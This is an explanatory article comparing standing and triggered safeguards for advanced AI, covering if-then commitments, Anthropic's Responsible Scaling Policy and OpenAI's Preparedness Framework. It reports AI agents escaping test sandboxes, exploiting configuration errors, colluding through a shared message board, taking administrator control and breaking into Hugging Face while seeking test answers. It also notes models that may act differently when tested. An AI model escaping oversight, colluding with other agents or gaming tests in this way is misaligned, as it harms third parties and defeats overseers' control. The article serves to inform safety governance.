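# Standing and triggered safeguards for advanced AI

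## How standing and triggered safeguards work

Safeguards for advanced AI are measures that companies and governments use to keep powerful AI models from doing serious harm, whether a person misuses the model or the model does something nobody asked for. They include sealed test environments, software that monitors a model's actions, limits on who may use it, and security around its weights, the stored numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. Standing safeguards apply to every model at all times, while triggered safeguards, often the strictest and most expensive, apply only once a developer has evidence that a particular model may be dangerous.

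A *standing safeguard* is a protection in force at all times. A *triggered safeguard* starts, or becomes stronger, only after a defined warning sign. Since late 2023, leading AI companies have written triggers into their safety policies as *if-then commitments*. These are promises to have stated protections in place if an AI model reaches a given level of dangerous capability, called a *capability threshold*. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gave the example of a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that consumers could not easily get that help from it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both work roughly this way. Such promises protect people only if the warning comes, somebody believes it, and enough time remains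 to act. This raises the question of how much protection should be in force before any warning.

### A wall and a fire brigade

A fire-resistant wall is a standing safeguard because it works without anyone switching it on. The Fire Protection Association's *What is passive fire protection?* makes roughly the same distinction between passive and active systems. Sprinklers and alarms activate, while passive protection generally stays in place. The wall divides a building into compartments, and the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Confining Fires by Compartmentation* gives two ways in which it protects people on the far side. The fire may go out before it gets through, or the wall may hold back flame and smoke until rescuers have brought everyone to safety. AIChE's *Strike the Right Balance between Active and Passive Fire Protection*, a guide for chemical engineers, lists among the drawbacks of passive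 protection that it slows a fire without cooling it or reliably stopping its spread.

A fire brigade is a triggered safeguard. It works only if someone smells smoke, realizes there is a fire, and calls in time for the crew to arrive and save the building. But one brigade serves a whole town, and it can put a fire out.

AI testing also uses both kinds of safeguard. Companies measure how well their models can hack by having them break into practice computers inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. After several Claude models reached real computer systems during such tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) made a hardened sandbox the default for every hacking evaluation. The sandbox has no internet access and is open only to the model's own interface, and the default includes a configuration check before each evaluation. This default is a standing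 safeguard because it does not depend on how well a particular model hacks. Anthropic extended the idea in October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

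Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, reaching a "Critical" threshold triggers extra safeguards while a model is still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines two ways a model can cross the threshold for hacking. The first is to find, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached this threshold. The company began moving Astra into isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access, and paused any work on the model that did not yet meet the stricter standard.

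### The warning chain

A triggered safeguard depends on a *warning chain* of four steps that must happen in order: a signal appears, someone recognizes it, someone decides to act, and the action finishes in time. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford who studies warning systems, gives examples of failures at each step.

A triggered safeguard starts with a signal, and an organization can watch the wrong one. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, describes a study of the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles that she and a student delivered to NASA in 1990. They treated poorly bonded tiles as the warning sign and put the risk of losing a shuttle to tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA thought the figure too high. A contractor redid the analysis using the number of tiles that had come off in flight, which was one in 68 flights, and the estimate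 fell to 1 in 3,000. Then two more tiles came off, which brought it back to about 1 in 1,000. Unlike lost tiles, poorly bonded tiles were common enough to count before anything went wrong. AI evaluations have a similar problem. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns that a model may seem to lack an ability in testing and then show it when someone prompts it differently, trains it a little further or gives it more tools.

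Organizations can fail to recognize a problem even when the signal is plain. The insurer State Farm noticed in 1998 that Firestone tires on Ford Explorers were blowing out, but Ford's warranty covered the car and Firestone's covered the tires, so the data were kept in separate places. By Paté-Cornell's account, Ford reacted only after some 500 injuries and 150 deaths. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer.

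Someone must still decide to act on a warning. Managers at NASA's Johnson Space Center read the 1990 tile study and concluded that it did not justify changing maintenance procedures. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. An organization can make this step more reliable by deciding in advance what to do if nobody is sure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for the company's highest-priority alerts. The system pages staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

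Last, a triggered safeguard works only if someone can carry out the response. Until the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, astronauts in orbit had no means of repairing a gap in the heat shield, so even a perfect warning after launch would not have let them fix it.

To put the chain into numbers, suppose that a real danger is on its way. Write S for the appearance of a signal, R for its recognition, D for the decision to act and A for action finished in time. The probability q that the whole chain works is

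q = P(S) × P(R | S) × P(D | S, R) × P(A | S, R, D)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Take illustrative values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. Each looks respectable by itself, yet q = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.35. Four links that all look sound deliver protection about a third of the time.

Fixing only one link has a limited effect. If the last step were certain to work, q would rise only to about 0.50. For the whole chain to work 90% of the time, each link would have to work about 97% of the time.

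The probabilities in this arithmetic have to be conditional because the links are not independent. A loud signal is easier to recognize and harder for a manager to dismiss, so multiplying four separate averages may give an answer that is too low. A danger may also give more than one warning. Two independent chances at 0.35 each would give a combined chance of about 0.58, but repeated warnings often go through the same flawed test or the same sceptical manager, in which case the second chance adds little.

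No one can estimate q from famous disasters either. As Paté-Cornell points out, an incident rarely becomes visible when people notice a signal and act on it, so the historical record contains far more chains that failed than chains that worked.

### Lead time and build time

*Lead time* is the time between a usable warning and the harm. *Build time* is the time it takes to put a safeguard in place once someone has decided to. A triggered safeguard will be in place before the harm only if the lead time covers the build time plus the time people spend recognizing the warning and arguing about it.

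AI safeguards can take anywhere from seconds to months to put into effect. OpenAI's Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Rebuilding a company's defenses takes months. In early April 2026, Anthropic put security ahead of other work across the company and moved roughly 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy, but most teams met their targets only by early summer. A trigger that gives three weeks' notice therefore leaves ample time to halt a model but far too little to rebuild a company's defenses.

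A pause can help when protections take longer to build than the lead time allows. If-then commitments usually include a promise to delay development or release until the protections are ready, which in effect extends the lead time to match the build time. Eleven days after OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra, it still had a significant number of the model's workloads on hold while engineers moved them to more secure environments. A pause works only where the company controls the source of the danger, so it does nothing about a copy that someone has already stolen or about a rival's model.

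### Missed warnings and false alarms

Every trigger needs a threshold, and any threshold produces errors. A *missed warning* is a real danger that does not set off the trigger. A *false alarm* is a warning, or a response to one, when no harm would have occurred anyway.

Paté-Cornell uses the household smoke alarm to illustrate the trade-off in setting a warning threshold. People tire of an alarm that is too sensitive and disconnect it, while one that is not sensitive enough sounds only when the fire is well under way. Lowering the threshold catches more fires and adds lead time, but it also causes more false alarms, such as those set off by toast.

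When dangerous models are rare, lowering the threshold can cause many more false alarms. Suppose that 5 models out of 100 have a dangerous ability. A demanding threshold flags 3 of the 5, along with 2 of the 95 harmless models. A lower threshold flags all 5, along with 19 harmless ones. About four in five alarms are now false, and the staff who handle them will come to expect that, which weakens later links in the chain. If the lower threshold raises the first link in the earlier example from 0.9 to 0.98, but weary reviewers let the second fall from 0.8 to 0.6, q falls from 0.35 to 0.29, and the more sensitive alarm leaves everyone less safe.

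Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better test. Until there is one, where to set the threshold depends partly on values, because someone has to judge how many needless pauses are worth accepting to avert one catastrophe. Paté-Cornell would base that judgment on how often the danger arises, how bad it is, how people respond given the alarm's past record, and how much good they can do with the lead time.

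With AI, a safeguard that worked can look the same from outside as a false alarm. When a strictly isolated model doesn't break out, the isolation may have stopped it, or there may have been no breakout to stop. Critics of an expensive pause can therefore always call it a false alarm.

### What speaks for each kind

The main advantage of triggered safeguards, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer, is that a well-designed commitment reduces the risk without burdening models that do not pose it. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. Waiting also lets developers try out tests and protections before regulators make them mandatory, and a safeguard designed today for a danger nobody has yet seen may turn out to be the wrong one. Conditional commitments can also draw wider political support. People who expect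 dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can sign the same commitment, since the sceptics think they will have to do little more than the testing.

Standing safeguards don't depend on a test detecting a danger, so they also work against dangers that tests missed or that nobody thought to test for. Karnofsky, though an advocate of triggers, concedes that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a model has a dangerous ability. He also notes that strong security for model weights would help against many threats, plausibly including some that nobody has identified yet.

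Standing protection costs money every year, including years in which nothing happens, and it can still fail. Engineers call the chance that a protective system does not work when needed its *probability of failure on demand*, and the term applies to walls as well as sprinklers. That probability often rises through neglect. Cheshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Active and passive fire protection* reminds businesses not to prop doors open with fire extinguishers, because an open door in a fire-resistant wall leaves a hole in the protection. The breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 followed much the same pattern. The company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, and an outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake. The instructions even stated that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic therefore now wants a check before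 every evaluation, which is part of the annual cost of standing protection.

### Between the poles

In practice, the choice between standing and triggered safeguards is a matter of degree. The Fire Protection Association notes that devices such as operable fire curtains, which are barriers that must move into place, have blurred the boundary in fire engineering.

Keeping a triggered safeguard able to start quickly has a *readiness cost*. Towns, for example, pay firefighters between fires because recruiting a crew after each emergency call would take too long. The more is spent on readiness, the closer a triggered safeguard comes to a standing one. OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule is a trigger, but the monitors behind it run all the time. They also form part of a *graduated response*, in which weak warnings lead to minor, reversible measures and strong warnings lead to more disruptive ones. Simple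 detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. Only the most serious findings lead to a page and a possible pause.

A developer can also activate a triggered safeguard early. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends a "buffer", in which protections start when tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present. *Precautionary activation* goes further and starts the safeguard because the developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, though nobody has shown that it has. OpenAI did this with Astra. *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), a brief notice for Bloomberg Government, reported a stance that goes further still, with the company assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk, the level below Critical. If a developer acts on such an assumption for every new model,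 it removes the first link of the warning chain, and the safeguard becomes close to standing protection.

Safeguards can also change from triggered to standing over time. Anthropic's offline sandboxes and OpenAI's practice of training research models without live internet access both followed security incidents, and both are now defaults. Standing and triggered safeguards can also back each other up. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models got past a standing barrier by exploiting a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Monitors caught it, and EconoTimes reports that the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Control Room also has a feature that fits neither category, which stops output from the company's most capable research models if the system itself becomes unavailable.

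## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky builds an if-then commitment around a *tripwire capability*, his term for a capability threshold, and then asks which protections would address the danger it poses. His main example is a model that helps a novice build a weapon of mass destruction. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise in weapons. A model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

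Two protections then become mandatory, because there are two ways to get the advice. A user might use a *jailbreak*, a pattern of dialogue that gets round the model's training to refuse, so the developer may offer the model only where determined users would reliably fail to get the advice. Someone who stole the weights could undo the refusal training, so the developer may store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get access to it. A developer that can't provide both protections should not release or keep the model. For a model without the capability, the only change is the testing.

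Karnofsky described the work as prototyping and warned that if extremely dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be ready to contain them. He also doubted that voluntary promises would keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and thought the scheme would eventually need regulation to back it.

### AI Safety Levels and the implied pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped protections into *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and it called for stronger barriers against jailbreaks and enough security to stop most non-state attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to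 define them once it better understood what such models could do.

Anthropic was supposed to pause if a model's protections fell behind its abilities. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's commitment to pause scaling or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

Anthropic's commitment always had an exception, which widened over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the old and new policies by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces that history. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about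 to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

Anthropic wanted the crossing of a threshold to trigger stronger safeguards inside the company. It also wanted the crossing to produce evidence it could take to other companies and to governments, which might then require the same safeguards of everyone. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) judged that the thresholds had worked fairly well for the first purpose but not for the second.

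### What the tests could show

The first problems were with the tests meant to signal when stronger safeguards were needed. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log of changes that the latest round of tests had finished three days late, and that some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area the tests had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, which was a sixfold increase in scale before a model reached the dangerous level.

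Anthropic thought that none of this had put anyone at much risk, and three days is trivial. The missing margin matters more, because without a margin a test result gives no lead time. Anthropic responded by dropping the sixfold figure, on the grounds that the science of testing could not support a precise number, and by requiring tests at least every six months instead of every three. It explained that rushed tests had been crowding out good ones. That is a fair reason, but the new schedule also gives a dangerous ability longer to appear between tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

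Anthropic then entered what it calls the "zone of ambiguity". Its models began to pass most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Karnofsky had explained this asymmetry in his primer two years earlier. Passing a quick test is easier than guiding a novice through making a weapon, so failing the test is good evidence that a model can't do the harder task, but passing it doesn't show that the model can.

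Such a test becomes less informative as models in general learn more biology. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in five is dangerous and that 98% of dangerous models pass a quick test. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability of danger from 20% to about 71%. Once 90% of harmless models pass, a pass raises it only to about 21%. A fail would still be reassuring, but the strongest models have mostly stopped failing.

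Better evidence takes longer to gather. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a wet laboratory, which is equipped for handling chemicals and biological material, but reported that the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. If a trial takes nine months and a stronger model comes out every three months, the results apply to a model three releases old. They may still be useful for calibrating quicker tests, but they come too late to warn about the newest model.

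As in biology, tests of a model's ability to do AI research were no longer conclusive. The policy's AI R&D-4 threshold covered models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and depended on judgments that were "more subjective than we would like". A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

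Anthropic dealt with that uncertainty by committing to a safeguard whether or not a model crossed AI R&D-4. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. A report is a modest safeguard, but it takes little enough work that Anthropic could write one every time and stop arguing about whether it was necessary.

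### How the level 3 safeguards started

Despite the ambiguity of these tests, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, without having shown that any model had crossed the biology threshold. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the changes he led at the company, Karnofsky (2026) explains that Anthropic felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

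This precautionary activation happened largely because, since October 2024, the policy had required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Doubt therefore counted in favour of protection. If Anthropic had instead required proof of danger before acting, the safeguards would still have been off when Karnofsky wrote in February 2026.

The last link, finishing the action in time, held for a different reason, which is that Anthropic had started early. It published its plans for the level 3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it switched them on, and many of the security measures were already in place by then. The protections against misuse were to have four layers:

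- controls on who gets access, with exemptions for vetted users;
- *classifiers*, smaller AI models that screen questions and answers as they pass and can block them;
- slower monitoring that takes a closer look at suspicious conversations afterwards;
- procedures for finding new jailbreaks and patching them quickly.

Building the classifiers was as much an organizational problem as a technical one. By Karnofsky's account, engineers had to fit them into production systems and keep running costs low, while other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and others ensured that partners selling access to Claude used the same classifiers. These groups had different managers and different views of what was dangerous. He believes that Anthropic would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks in this area without a policy very much like this one, because a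 written requirement gave everyone the same goal. He is much less sure that the goal deserved so much effort.

His verdict on security is more mixed. The policy led the company to hire more security staff and to limit how much data can leave its network, which makes it harder to copy out something as large as a model's weights. But he worries that this drew attention away from less exciting improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about the standard, with some thinking it meant that even a skilled employee with authorized access could not steal the weights, and others thinking it meant something less. He led the rewrite, so his testimony deserves some discount where it favours the new policy. It is more convincing where he admits that he overemphasized the security of model weights.

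The threshold failed as a warning to the outside world. Anthropic could turn on its own safeguards while unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, but that uncertainty is a weak argument for making every other company do the same. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk, yet late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act.

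### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

The next level was harder to meet. Karnofsky writes that people generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic cites a finding by the research organization RAND that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Building the safeguards would take longer than the expected lead time, perhaps by years, so Anthropic could keep its promise only by pausing.

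Karnofsky did not think Anthropic should pause alone. He expected rivals to carry on, and he expected most outsiders who had seen no clear proof of danger to think the company was raising a false alarm. He also thought the prospect of a pause was already affecting the company's work. Preparation for level 3 had been urgent and focused, but the goals for level 4 were so daunting that staff could choose only between long shots and general improvements to security. He felt that risk assessment had also come under distorting pressure. Williams and Freund explain that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would cause the company enormous harm.

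This is a weakness in triggered safeguards generally. When the people who interpret the warning signal know how expensive the response will be, that knowledge affects their interpretation, so a stricter response can make a trigger less likely to fire.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the language that had implied a unilateral pause. Anthropic split the old commitments into two lists. The first contains what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other companies don't. Security strong enough to resist most state attackers moved to the second list.

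The change introduced two new kinds of document. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public, nonbinding goals for security and other safety work, and Anthropic grades itself against them. *Risk Reports*, due every three to six months, describe what the company's models can do, how they might cause catastrophe, which protections are in place and how much risk remains. They must also explain why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk.

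Williams and Freund point out that the starting position has changed too. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future protections and could relax them if competitors did not keep up. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. Both versions formally depend on what competitors do, but when nobody knows what competitors are doing, Anthropic stays at its starting position.

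### What is standing and what is still conditional

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, mostly in small ways. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. Later that month it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The May and July versions reworked two of the capability thresholds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the main parts work as follows.

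| Protection or duty | When it applies | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training; Anthropic will maintain or improve them whatever rivals do | Triggered at first, now close to standing |
| Risk Reports | Every three to six months | Standing |
| Confidential channel for staff to report breaches; roughly yearly outside check that procedures were followed | At all times | Standing |
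| Outside review of a Risk Report | When the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks | Triggered |
| Delaying development or release | When Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, or when every competitor at that level has strong protections and Anthropic has yet to match them | Triggered, largely by what rivals do |
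| Matching a rival's better protection | When there is strong evidence that it works better and costs no more; no promise to delay | Triggered by what a rival does |

The safeguards that apply at all times are mostly disclosure and procedural duties. These duties can make the other links work better, since more people have a chance to notice a bad argument when at least 200 employees can read a report in full. They do not by themselves stop a model from doing anything. The main physical barrier in the table is the set of level 3 protections, which began as a triggered safeguard and has stayed on.

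To decide whether to delay in 2023, Anthropic had to assess what its own model could do, which was already uncertain. Now it must also assess what its competitors' unreleased models can do and how well they are protected, which is harder. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these scenarios applies and will have to use its judgment.

The capability threshold in those conditions is also very high. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress roughly doubles, probably because AI is doing the research. If computing power and better algorithms normally multiplied a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one and multiply scale by 81. By the time anyone can measure such a change, the next few models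 may already be in development. To allow for this, Anthropic counts expected as well as observed acceleration. It also suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

The Roadmap is weak in a different way, because its goals follow a calendar. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This improved a standing safeguard, and the public target may well have helped. But meeting a deadline does not show whether protection has kept up with the models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its roadmap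 in October that rules against releasing dangerous models might need to be paired with a rule on the pace of research.

### A broken promise?

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on, even though the written policy gave the company ways out, because staff had described it in much firmer terms. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, scolding a critic who doubted that the conditions for a pause were clear. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus was bound to keep him from steering toward the Sirens. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gained trust and recruits from that impression and should accept the consequences of undoing it. Even so, he thinks it is better to drop a promise openly than to break it quietly later.

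Karnofsky accepts part of this, writing that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause. But he had always regarded the policy as a first draft, and he thinks a rigid promise about a fast-changing technology can end up requiring the wrong thing. People who have to carry out an unreasonable rule tend to follow it literally while resenting its purpose. He would rather get the most risk reduction for a given commercial burden.

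Both can be right, since one is about what the company owed people and the other is about which policy works best from here. But the broken expectation also matters in practice for anyone designing triggered safeguards. A promise to act later is useful largely because others can plan around it, and if a company can revise the promise as the time to act approaches, they have to discount it in advance. Williams and Freund, who were negative about the new policy at first and warmed to it, had already discounted this promise because they thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, so they lost less when it was removed. They still expect its removal to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and they note that Anthropic mostly evaluates itself under the new system.

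The other complaint is that requirements change when they become inconvenient, and Anthropic's changelog partly supports this. In October 2024 the company downgraded one threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive independently, to a checkpoint that leads to more testing. In May 2025, the month it activated the level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, two weeks after admitting how hard it had become to rule out that a model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, it removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

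Anthropic has an explanation for each change. It decided that the self-copying abilities it originally described did not call for level 3 protection. It argued that insiders mattered less because the biological danger came from many users getting access to an unguarded model, which a jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. Karnofsky had been pushing for the February rewrite for about a year, so it is unlikely to have been a reaction to one model. The changelog also contains additions, including a new threshold in 2025 for models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. None of this proves that Anthropic changed a threshold to avoid reaching it. But the company set the thresholds, ran most of the tests and knew what a positive result would require of it, so an outsider can't easily tell whether it made a change because it had learned something or because it wanted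 to avoid those requirements.

Some critics object to conditional promises as such, arguing that years of work on tests and thresholds drew talent away from rules that would apply immediately, such as legal liability for harm, licensing or limits on building data centres. Karnofsky replies that he has seen little political support for slowing AI down by any means. He also thinks a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point the original policy implied, because the world would have lost useful safety research and much general learning about the technology while barely reducing catastrophic risk.

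The best general argument for waiting is that the models of 2023 posed little catastrophic danger and researchers needed stronger ones to study. But it depends on somebody stopping when the danger becomes serious, and version 3.0 of the policy removed the promise to do that. Habryka's side of the argument also has a weakness, because a rule that takes effect immediately still has to pass, and in 2023 there was no sign that a global pause would.

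### Two hacking models in April 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both appeared in April 2026, and both were exceptionally good at hacking. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their results on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. No earlier model in the comparison had completed it.

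OpenAI had a capability threshold for hacking, but Anthropic did not. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to hacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and it triggered safeguards for GPT-5.5. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said that advanced hacking could pose serious risks but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, two months before Mythos Preview appeared, and did not explain why. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such attacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale that the policy addresses.

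Even without a trigger, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release. It gave selected organizations access for defensive work, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers did. This was arguably stricter than OpenAI's threshold required, because a developer can release a "High" model once it has suitable safeguards.

Anthropic had no rule that an outsider could have checked beforehand. Someone reading the policy in March could not have worked out that a model with these abilities would be kept off general release, or what would have to change before it could be released. The company made a careful decision, but it could have made a different one without breaking its policy. It was easier to hold OpenAI to its rule, although companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders have difficulty verifying whether a model has crossed a threshold.

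The results of the simulated attack also depended heavily on how the test was run. Scores rose with the amount of text the model could process during an attempt, by as much as 59% between a budget of 10 million and 100 million *tokens*, the small chunks of text in which models read and write, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes on one budget might finish on a larger one, and a patient attacker can buy more tokens. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, since two successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Anterola and colleagues would therefore fix the budget and the number of attempts in advance, and trigger stronger safeguards once a model's success rate is clearly above zero.

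### A delay without a threshold

On 30 November 2026, nine months after giving up its implied commitment to pause, Anthropic announced a delay to its latest model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed the model's public release and limited staff use of it while strengthening protections against misuse and unauthorized hacking. *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks to the model's training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models and that the delay could be extended if progress was unsatisfactory by January. OpenAI had also halted work on its strongest models earlier in the year.

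Anthropic delayed the release because it judged its existing protections inadequate for the model, though no published capability threshold required it to wait. The 2023 policy would have required the same delay, and Anthropic's decision is evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks may be too short to count as an extended period, though Amodei calls such delays costly.

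In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he is now convinced that developers need to slow down. Johnson reports that, of the ways a government might make them do so, Amodei prefers blocking the training and release of new models until matching safeguards exist. This is close to the commitment Anthropic had dropped, except that it would also bind competitors. Until such a law passes, Anthropic's leaders decide for themselves when a delay begins and how much progress is enough to end it.

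## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a written threshold in 2026 for hacking ability that would trigger stronger safeguards. That July, its models broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack.

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether an AI model can find a software flaw and turn it into a working attack. OpenAI gave it to *agents*, models that use software tools to work through long tasks by themselves, inside an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were looking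 for the answers to the test, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part. The detailed dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), whose key findings the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate. OpenAI chose what to disclose about its own mistakes, but the account is unflattering enough to be fairly credible.

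### Three warnings before the breach

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the service into a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately. By 26 May, some of them had also accessed the internet during tasks where OpenAI had not allowed it. Around that time, more than six weeks before the breach, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw the disallowed internet access.

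The second warning came on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Agents had taken administrator control of the shared service the previous day, and a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

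Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked the service out. The outage triggered a third alert on 5 July, and this time the responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route they knew about. By 6 July they had a rebuilt version running, and the rebuild had incidentally wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face three days later.

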